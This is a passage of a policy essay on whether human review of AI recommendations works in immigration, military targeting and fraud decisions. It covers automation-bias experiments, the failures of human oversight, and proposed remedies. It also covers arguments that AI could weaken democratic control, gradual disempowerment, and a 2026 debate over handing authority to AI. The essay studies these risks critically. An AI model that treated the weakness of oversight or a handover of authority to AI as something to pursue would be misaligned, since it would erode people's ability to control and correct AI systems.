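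The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and the generic AI led its users to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Yet these participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. A biased tool can therefore change outcomes even if reviewers often ignore it. If its advice raises a group's chance of losing a close decision from 50% to 55%, the group loses 500 more of every 10,000 such decisions, and no single reviewer's record would look suspicious.

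Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices. Their data support this only in part. People who said they preferred men or Germans did tend to choose them, but this tendency was about as strong without AI as with either AI, so the AI apparently neither reduced nor worsened the effect of these preferences.

Adding up numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for a job, and the AI was a small statistical model. Choosing between two applicants also differs from checking a fraud flag. But the participants were professionals who make similar decisions for a living, and a direct warning did not stop the tool's bias from affecting their choices.

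### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, they usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

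People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how often they made errors, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also had little reason to resist the advice, since they got only 53% right in practice rounds with no time limit, and guessing would get 50%.

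In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, cadets changed their answer to follow the advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the earlier participants.

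This result is encouraging and is the best evidence so far that some reviewers do much better than others, though the reason is less clear. The cadets got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the public, and knew more about AI. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

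The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when its source was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing, although both were equally likely to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues take this difference as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life. But an agency that tells its staff how thoroughly it has tested a tool may make them more likely to accept the tool's remaining mistakes.

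People can also fail by rejecting good advice, which is called *algorithm aversion*. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed bad advice. That figure is probably much too high. It is based on 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions ≈ 524). It therefore seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so that keeping the answer did not mean rejecting advice.

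Both kinds of failure have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot missile system's automated identification made errors and partly because operators routinely left it on automatic settings. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it, according to Kahn and colleagues.

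### When a person makes the machine's answer worse

A reviewer who catches some errors may introduce others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an official does when approving or refusing an application.

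The averages hide a useful pattern, which two tasks from a single study illustrate. The AI was equally accurate at both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were good at recognising birds, so they could presumably tell when the AI had made a mistake. They were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and they overruled the AI in the wrong cases often enough that the combination scored four percentage points lower than the AI alone. Across the 106 experiments, too, the combination did better than either people or AI alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

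Much government work probably resembles the hotel reviews. An officer who refuses a visitor visa never learns whether the applicant would have gone home, so years of experience may do little to improve the officer's judgement. The professionals in the European experiment also complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. By contrast, an agent looking at an image from a border tower can see straight away whether it shows a person or a cow.

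All these experiments predate today's best models. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that a reviewer will lower accuracy more often. An agency therefore cannot assume that adding a person makes a system more accurate. Lower accuracy would not settle whether to remove the reviewer, since accuracy on a fixed set of questions is only one reason to have an official decide.

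### Failures that short experiments miss

The aircraft test measured only what people do with advice they receive. A reviewer can also miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have documented such omissions with older kinds of automation, in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Kahn and colleagues could not test for them, because participants who got no advice could not change their answer. Omissions matter in government, where they include the fraudulent visa application that no officer opens, and perhaps the mistaken belief before the Minab strike that Maven would flag old intelligence.

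Some reviewers have too little time or information to disagree. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their main test because part of the aircraft was hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice. That was the right choice for measuring automation bias, but the 8.3% therefore describes reviewers who had the evidence in front of them, unlike an officer who sees only a risk score. The test also allowed less time than even the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers described, though Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

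Reviewers can also lose skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias weakens competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not detect a loss of skill over several years. Today's asylum caseworkers learned to find the important parts of a 50-page transcript without help, but a recruit who has always had a summary may never learn to notice what it leaves out.

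Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, so 5% of final decisions are wrong. An improved version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch just a tenth of its errors, so 1.8% of final decisions are wrong. The public is better off, but reviewers now correct one case in 500 instead of one in 20, and the agency may still present them as its main safeguard.

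### Ben Green's case against relying on review

Results like these led the American scholar Ben Green to argue that human oversight often protects agencies more than it protects the public. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. He found that these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, while most of the research suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

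He also concludes that if review does not work, requiring it can do harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe. An agency that might have hesitated to let software judge people can adopt it once an official has to sign off. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

*Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study by Feier and colleagues which implies that people can shift blame for a bad result more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. An agency might then tell a refused applicant that an officer made the decision, while the officer says that the computer recommended it.

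Green would let agencies use algorithms, but not let the algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits a high-stakes decision, with evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, no matter who reviews the output. It would then publish its case, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

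Green's proposal would reverse the way the US Department of Homeland Security uses human review. The department would have to show how often officers catch wrong leads from ELITE, its deportation tool, before relying on their review.

Poor review may still be better than none. In the invented fraud example at the start, the reviewer overturned only 30% of the wrong flags, but this cleared 147 honest people. Even if a better reviewer might have cleared 400, those 147 people would not want the agency to dismiss this one.

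Whether this answers Green depends on what the agency would do without a reviewer. If it would use the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer helps, provided the reviewer does not also overturn too many correct flags. But if the agency would have dropped the tool without the promise of review, the review is part of the reason the other 343 honest people have a finding of fraud against them. Officers working alone might have made the same mistake about some of them, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually helped people. An agency therefore needs to compare its officers alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same cases. The Home Office compared only officers alone with officers using the software.

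Green's view of reviewers now looks a little too pessimistic, since the cadets resisted wrong advice more than nine times out of ten when they could check it. But this result strengthens his proposal, because if reviewers vary this much by group and task, an agency can't know how good its own are without testing them.

### What might make review work

Several remedies are popular, but few have good measurements behind them.

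| Remedy | What researchers have measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the machine's | Cadets who did this followed 8.3% of wrong advice, and the public 18.2% | Whether they would have followed more if they had seen the advice first |
| Hide the machine's confidence score | Showing a score made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined | Whether it matters for officials with large caseloads |
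| Limit the caseload | Harder rounds, with less time and more of the aircraft hidden, raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points | How much of this came from the time limit |
| Seed known errors | No effect measured in these experiments | Whether it keeps reviewers alert |
| Rotate cases, so that officials decide some without the machine | No effect measured in these experiments | Whether it preserves skill |

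There seems to be no published government trial of any of these remedies for AI recommendations in immigration, targeting or financial supervision.

The most natural remedy is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so that they look at the evidence without its influence. This also gives the agency a record of how often officials change their minds and in which direction. However, officials save much less time, since they have to do the whole job themselves first. The remedy also cannot help with files the software never sends to a person. An agency could require it for refusals and detentions, where mistakes do the most harm, and skip it for routine approvals.

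Explanations of an AI's output made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, and neither did confidence scores, though designers often present explanations as the way to keep people in control. In the European experiment, both AIs showed how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant. The professionals could therefore see that the generic AI counted being a woman against an applicant, but the outcomes were still biased.

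Making people aware of their own bias may help somewhat. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment where participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, with advice from a simulated AI. Bias in their choices fell by 13% when they took an implicit association test first, which measures how quickly someone links a group with good or bad qualities. The test is inexpensive, but most of the bias remained, and the effect could easily wear off for an officer who handles files every day.

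Seeding errors most deserves a trial, because it would measure how often reviewers miss errors even if it didn't help them catch more. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. An immigration agency could plant 50 files with known mistakes over a year and withdraw each one before it affected anyone. If officers caught 20 of them, the agency would know that its review catches between 28% and 54% of such mistakes. Armed forces should do this only in exercises, since a false target in a live list might get through review. Seeding would be a fairly inexpensive way to gather the kind of evidence Green wants.

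Rotation would give officers practice in judging without the model. Canada's immigration department already sends some of its model's approvals to officers for full review, which tests the model. If officers decided these files without knowing the model's result, they would get this practice too.

Of the possible remedies, managers are least likely to welcome a limit on caseloads, because they usually buy the software to get through more cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that earlier studies linked time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance. Nobody seems to have worked out how many visa files or proposed targets a person can properly review in a day. An agency could find out by varying the number and counting how many deliberately planted errors its staff caught.

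The same paper cites evidence that people rely less blindly on machines when they expect to answer for their decisions. For the same reason, *Computer Says No* suggests direct contact between officials and the people whose cases they decide. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

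But accountability works only if officials have to answer both for accepting wrong recommendations and for rejecting right ones. Britain's immigration enforcement tool does not meet that condition, because it prompts officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

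## Does handing these functions to AI weaken democratic control?

Using AI could change who controls the state even if a government could prove that its reviewers catch every mistake. Officials in a democracy have to carry out what an elected government lawfully decides, or elections would change very little. But someone must also be able to stop that government when it breaks the law, and voters must be able to find out what it did. AI will probably make a government's orders easier to carry out, and most arguments that it weakens democracy concern the people and institutions that can currently obstruct those orders.

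### Officials who refuse or leak

A president who wants to break the law needs help from officials who may refuse. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that AI could remove this obstacle. Officials may resist an unlawful order because the law protects them if they refuse, because a later administration may prosecute them if they obey, or because their consciences object. None of these reasons applies to software unless somebody builds in a substitute, and by default its makers will train it to obey. If such software takes over the officials' work, it will carry out orders that some of them would have refused.

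Leaks would become rarer too. The My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed all became public because insiders disclosed them. Software designed to protect secrets will not leak them, so officials may prefer it for the work they most want to hide. They could also use AI agents online without revealing that the agents belong to the government, for instance to hack a rival politician.

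AI can weaken democratic control without replacing every official. Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 officials, and each has an independent 3% chance of exposing it (the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one exposes it is about 78%. If software handles most of the tasks and only 5 officials are involved, the chance falls to about 14%.

The argument is weak where it assumes that officials resist. ICE officers almost never rejected their tool's recommendations to detain. The acting chairman of the humanities endowment objected to some of the grant cancellations, but the letters still went out under his name. Neither example involves an official who thought an order was criminal, but they suggest that pressure from above already suppresses a good deal of resistance.

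In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) expects AI to increase the president's control over the executive branch. Under the theory of the *unitary executive*, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. One person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees, but a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's likely wishes. It could also predict the president's view on matters he has never heard of, such as a particular wetlands permit. Rozenshtein also gives a real but more limited example. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Officials could presumably use the same software to look for dissent.

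An obvious objection is that civil servants are unelected, so an official who quietly delays a lawful policy is overruling the voters, whether the policy is to deport people or to expand asylum. Rozenshtein raises this objection, noting that a model that applied the president's preferences everywhere might look like perfect democratic accountability. He rejects it and suggests that the bureaucracy's messy independence may protect the country from tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues are more cautious and accept that reasonable people disagree about how much officials should slow a president down.

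The reply is good only where the orders are lawful, because winning an election does not entitle a president to break laws that an elected Congress passed. Ideally, software would carry out lawful orders quickly and refuse the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply automatically with court orders, or alert Congress to abuses.

Some safeguards look achievable, such as a log that a system's operators cannot delete, which would be more reliable than most human witnesses. It is much harder to build a system that refuses unlawful orders, because lawyers often disagree about what is lawful. If the president's lawyers approve a doubtful reading of a statute and no court has ruled, software that obeys them provides no check. But if the software can act on a different reading, a machine can block an elected government, which is a worse version of the original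 objection to civil servants.

A supplier that voluntarily trained in such refusals would also take a commercial risk in the United States. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic, held that training a model to refuse tasks is a way to "manipulate" it. Congress could remove the risk by requiring the refusals. Until it does, models will probably obey by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues are right to worry about that. Their argument justifies compulsory logs and compliance with court orders more clearly than keeping every official in place.

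### Decisions that nobody can explain

People can challenge a decision only if they know the reason for it. A complicated model may select someone for reasons that not even its designers can explain, and if the model is also classified, outsiders cannot examine it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination the "double black box", with the AI's opacity as the inner box and national security secrecy as the outer one. In Rozenshtein's account of the idea, Congress cannot oversee systems it cannot see or understand, and it depends on the executive for the information it would need.

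In the cases so far, secrecy has been a bigger problem than the opacity of the software. Canada's visa model is a decision tree that its reviewers praised as transparent, but the immigration department keeps the rules secret. People wrote the rules for Britain's enforcement tool, yet campaigners spent a year trying to get documents about it. Opacity matters more with language models, because even someone with full access to the software cannot easily tell why an asylum summary left out an arrest.

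Human decisions can be as hard to explain as those made by AI. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, notes that immigration judges rarely write decisions on bond, and that the few they write are short and contain little reasoning. An officer may also disbelieve an applicant partly because of the applicant's accent without knowing it.

A model is also easier to test than an officer. An auditor can take 1,000 old files, change only the applicant's nationality and run them again. If 60 results change, either nationality affects the model's decisions or the model is inconsistent, which the auditor can check by running the unchanged files twice. The auditor can't test an officer this way, because the officer would remember the files.

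This answers the complaint about opacity fairly well, but only for someone with access to the model. An agency that keeps its software secret cannot defend it as testable. A test can also reveal a pattern without explaining why the model flagged a particular man. A judge reviewing his case needs that explanation, and a language model can write a fluent one that has little to do with how it reached the result. The double black box is therefore a strong reason to give courts and cleared auditors access to government models, but a weaker reason to prefer human officials, unless they can explain themselves better.

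### Acting before anyone can object

Courts protect people best when they can stop the government before it does something irreversible. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI could let the government act too quickly for courts to intervene, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which is hard to win from the federal government and may be worth little to someone it has already deported.

Suppose an agency starts revoking visas on an unlawful ground, and a judge takes ten days to order it to stop. Staff who revoke 200 visas a day will have revoked 2,000 by then. Software that revokes 10,000 a day will have revoked 100,000. (These numbers are also invented.)

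Rozenshtein imagines a faster case, in which a foreign military's AI probes the American electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. The US military's system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds, chooses a counterattack in under a second and disrupts the other country's air defences within three minutes. An officer learns about it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and Congress later that day from CNN.

Much of what governments do cannot happen at the speed of software. Software can list a million people for deportation overnight, but ICE still needs officers to arrest them and planes to remove them. Courts can also reverse some automated decisions in bulk. If one faulty rule revoked 100,000 visas, a single judgment might restore them all, whereas 100,000 separate decisions by officers might each need an appeal. The argument that speed weakens democratic control is therefore most convincing for acts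 that are digital, such as cyberattacks, or irreversible, such as air strikes.

The rise in immigration cases at Canada's Federal Court, whether or not automation caused it, shows that volume alone can overwhelm courts even when each decision is slow.

Legislatures can also fall behind when AI enforces existing laws more fully than lawmakers expected. American lawmakers have always assumed that the government will miss or ignore most violations. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to pursue the serious cases, so a system that found every visa overstay and started proceedings against each person would be more severe than Congress intended. One could answer that equal enforcement is fairer, and that voters who dislike a fully enforced law should change it. Rozenshtein partly agrees, since such a system might treat identical violations identically and make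 fewer errors than people. But the president would still choose which laws to enforce this way. An administration could lawfully pursue every visa overstay and hardly any of the employers who hire people who overstay.

Congress could slow automated decisions by requiring software to hold any irreversible action for 48 hours, except in an emergency. The exception would need a narrow definition, because the United States has more than 40 declared national emergencies in force.

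### A state that needs fewer people

Voting is only one reason governments listen to their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the others may matter more. States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Governments that needed educated workers built schools, and those that needed motivated soldiers extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up to work and obey. If AI replaces the workers whose wages the state taxes, and then the soldiers and officials too, governments will have less reason to care what people want, even if elections continue.

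Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, which get more of their revenue from abroad, for example by selling oil, than from taxes. Their rulers can spend without asking taxpayers for money, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending, and a long general strike halves those taxes. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies supply 80% of the revenue and people only 20%, the same strike costs it 10%.

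The analogy between oil and AI revenue holds well on this point, because in both cases the money comes from something most citizens do not control. It is a poor guide to whether an established democracy would collapse. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. Many oil-rich autocracies were never democracies. Oil therefore seems more likely to keep autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies, and AI revenue might have the same effect.

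The source of the money also differs. An oil state typically owns its oil, while AI profits go to private companies, some of them foreign. A government that lived on taxes from those companies would depend on them rather than on its voters. Britain's trouble leaving Palantir's health service contract is a small example of such dependence.

The analogy with oil wealth understates the danger in one respect. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace those who refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas autonomous weapons and automated surveillance might. Kulveit and colleagues note that rebellion has always been the last resort of people with no other influence, and a state with these tools could probably stop a rebellion early.

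This is the most speculative of the arguments. Kulveit and colleagues themselves put labour's share of US national income at about 60%, where it has stayed for over a century, and no government in the three fields has come close to running without people. There is more immediate evidence that some of the work needs far fewer of them. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Maven, the US military's targeting software, can do what once took 2,000. If that is right, a commander needs the cooperation of 1,980 fewer people, which leaves fewer who could refuse orders or leak information well before the tax base becomes a concern.

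Competition could push governments to replace more human judgement with AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes a similar argument about companies in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. If human managers only slow a business down, he argues, its owners have a powerful incentive to remove them. Armies face the same incentive. Governments face much less competition in deciding asylum claims, so they have more freedom to keep people involved.

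### From noncitizens to everyone else

Mackler argues that immigration is where governments build tools they will later use on the whole population. Noncitizens have the weakest constitutional protection, courts defer most to the government in their cases, and politicians face few consequences for treating them badly. Once a targeting system works, she writes, extending it to citizens requires different data but no new legal theory. She cites as a precedent the surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress meant some of the new powers to be temporary, but they became permanent, and watchlists and biometric databases that the government first used mainly on noncitizens now affect everyone.

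Extending these tools from noncitizens to citizens would be harder than Mackler suggests, because citizens have stronger rights and can vote. An administration that used ICE's deportation map to find people behind on their taxes would face lawsuits and angry members of Congress from both parties. Mackler also describes the tools that spread but not those that governments dropped. Britain withdrew its visa-sorting algorithm, and ICE retired the Hurricane Score, its estimate of who would abscond.

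Even so, post-9/11 surveillance is a serious precedent for tools spreading from noncitizens to citizens. Immigration databases already hold information about both, since they include relatives and neighbours who may be citizens. Governments also do not always start with noncitizens. DOGE used ChatGPT to help choose which American scholars' grants to cancel. Mackler has shown that such tools can spread, but not how often they do.

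The argument has force even if a tool never spreads. People who cannot vote depend entirely on notice, reasons and courts to protect them from the state, so a secret tool removes more of their protection than it would a citizen's. Mackler's most practical proposal is to suspend any federal system that lacks the published privacy assessment a 2002 law already requires. Records from a lawsuit show that USCIS, the US immigration benefits agency, expanded its asylum text scanner nationwide before anyone had approved the scanner's privacy assessment.

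### The case for letting software decide

All these arguments compare AI with human officials, so it matters how good the officials are. In American asylum cases, their record is poor. *Refugee Roulette*, a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues that Frankel cites, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another judge in the same court granted it to 88%. The judges' caseloads may have differed, but hardly enough to explain that gap, so for many applicants, which judge they got must have mattered more than anything they said.

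Politics adds to the problems in immigration courts. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which can dismiss them at will. According to reporting that Frankel cites, the Trump administration fired nearly 100 of about 700 judges in 2025, focusing on those who granted asylum more often than average. The law also changes with the government. Immigration authorities accepted in 2014 that some victims of domestic violence could qualify for asylum, reversed this in 2018, restored it in 2021 and reversed it again in 2025.

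Frankel proposes letting software make more of the first decisions. Because a model has no career, its output should be the same whichever party is in power, rather like an independent agency's decisions. He would write the model into a formal regulation, so that officials could change it only after publishing the proposed change and considering public comments. An independent committee would check the model regularly.

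He also wants faster approvals for people who deserve them. USCIS had more than 11.5 million pending applications in June 2025. Some applicants are waiting for U visas, which protect victims of certain crimes who help the police. Each must submit a certificate from a law enforcement official that covers the main requirements. An official has testified that initial background checks can take 15 to 30 days, but applicants often wait more than two and a half years. A delay that long is a failure of government, and software could screen these claims.

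The benefits of speed are easy to accept, but Frankel's hope that software will resist political pressure is harder to reconcile with his main example, the ICE tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. Frankel reads this as people spoiling a decent algorithm, but even on that reading, the algorithm was easy to spoil. ICE changed its officers' recommendations by editing one program, whereas the administration had to fire dozens of people to change how immigration judges decide, which drew national attention.

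Frankel's regulation, the best part of his proposal, would make such edits slower and more visible, but it could not keep politics out of the law the model applies. Even a perfectly independent model would have granted some domestic violence claims in 2017 and refused similar ones in 2019, because the attorney general had changed the rule.

Consistency can also mean making the same mistake every time. Suppose 100 people have equally strong claims, and half the judges would accept them. About 50 people would win, which is unfair to the other 50. A consistent model would accept all 100 or none. If it is wrong, none of the claims goes to a more careful judge, and the error may be harder to notice because no conflicting decisions reveal it.

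Like O'Keefe and colleagues, Frankel wants a check on a president's power over individuals. Frankel hopes that AI can provide this check, while O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI will remove it. The example of the detention tool supports their fear, at least where the agency that uses the software can also change it.

### When it is legitimate to delegate

Democracies have long handed power to experts whom few voters understand. Congress lets agencies write rules on medicines and air pollution, then uses administrative law to keep them in check. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on this experience to propose what he calls preliminary criteria for a narrower question, whether AI should help write and run the rules for AI. The criteria also suit immigration, war and financial supervision surprisingly well, probably because supervising AI poses the same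 problem as supervising agencies. The supervisors have less expertise than the agency or AI system they oversee, and it may not pursue their aims.

The table applies his criteria to Frankel's proposed U visa screening and to the ICE tool after the 2017 edit.

| Criterion | AI screening of U visa claims | ICE's detention tool after 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, limited task under clear guidance | Yes, checking the certificate and the application | Partly, since the task was limited but ICE had removed one of the possible answers |
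| Outside the areas reserved for people | Probably, if officers handle every refusal | Doubtful, because detention takes away someone's liberty |
| True reasons and a proper process | Fairly easy, because the certificate covers the main requirements | Poor, because detained people could not see or challenge the result |
| Public participation | Only if the agency consults people before adopting the rules | No sign of any |
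| Greater competence than the people it replaces | Very likely on speed, and easy to test on accuracy | Unlikely, because it could no longer recommend release to anyone |

The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest for modern AI to meet. American courts require an agency to give the reasons it actually had, and reject plausible ones it made up afterwards. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to inspect a model's internal workings or written reasoning, which might eventually show more than anyone can learn about an official's mind. An agency that cannot yet inspect its software this way could limit it to decisions a person can check from the file.

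Caputo also suggests that some areas should be left to people however good AI becomes, and gives autonomous military AI as a possible example. He thinks humans might have to design the key rules there, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that designs them. These areas cannot be chosen on accuracy alone. Even if software made slightly fewer mistakes, a legislature might reasonably reserve detention decisions for officials because it wants someone to be answerable for them.

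### The AI companies' argument in November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued about a broader version of this question. Madison Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

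Three days earlier Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, without naming Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who also did not name the company, had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

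Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI" (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for praising human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

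Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover to AI, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball of OpenAI told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry mostly expect AI to take over because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

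All these people have products to sell, and their stated positions are closer than the quarrel makes them seem. Amodei's argument that legitimacy matters more than efficiency is a good reason not to give asylum decisions to software just because it is faster. But his distinction between governing and completing a task does not settle the cases in immigration, war and financial supervision. An agency can describe choosing whom to deport as a task, in which software matches records, ranks names and sends the list to an officer. It is also governing, because the state is using force against a particular person. Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies used them first, which would make some decisions to kill a task for AI.

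Policy Letter 11-01, the 2011 US guidance on contractors, makes this distinction better by classifying work according to whether it exercises sovereign power by its nature. Ordering someone's removal from the country exercises that power, unlike driving a car, even if the case is simple and the software is nearly always right.
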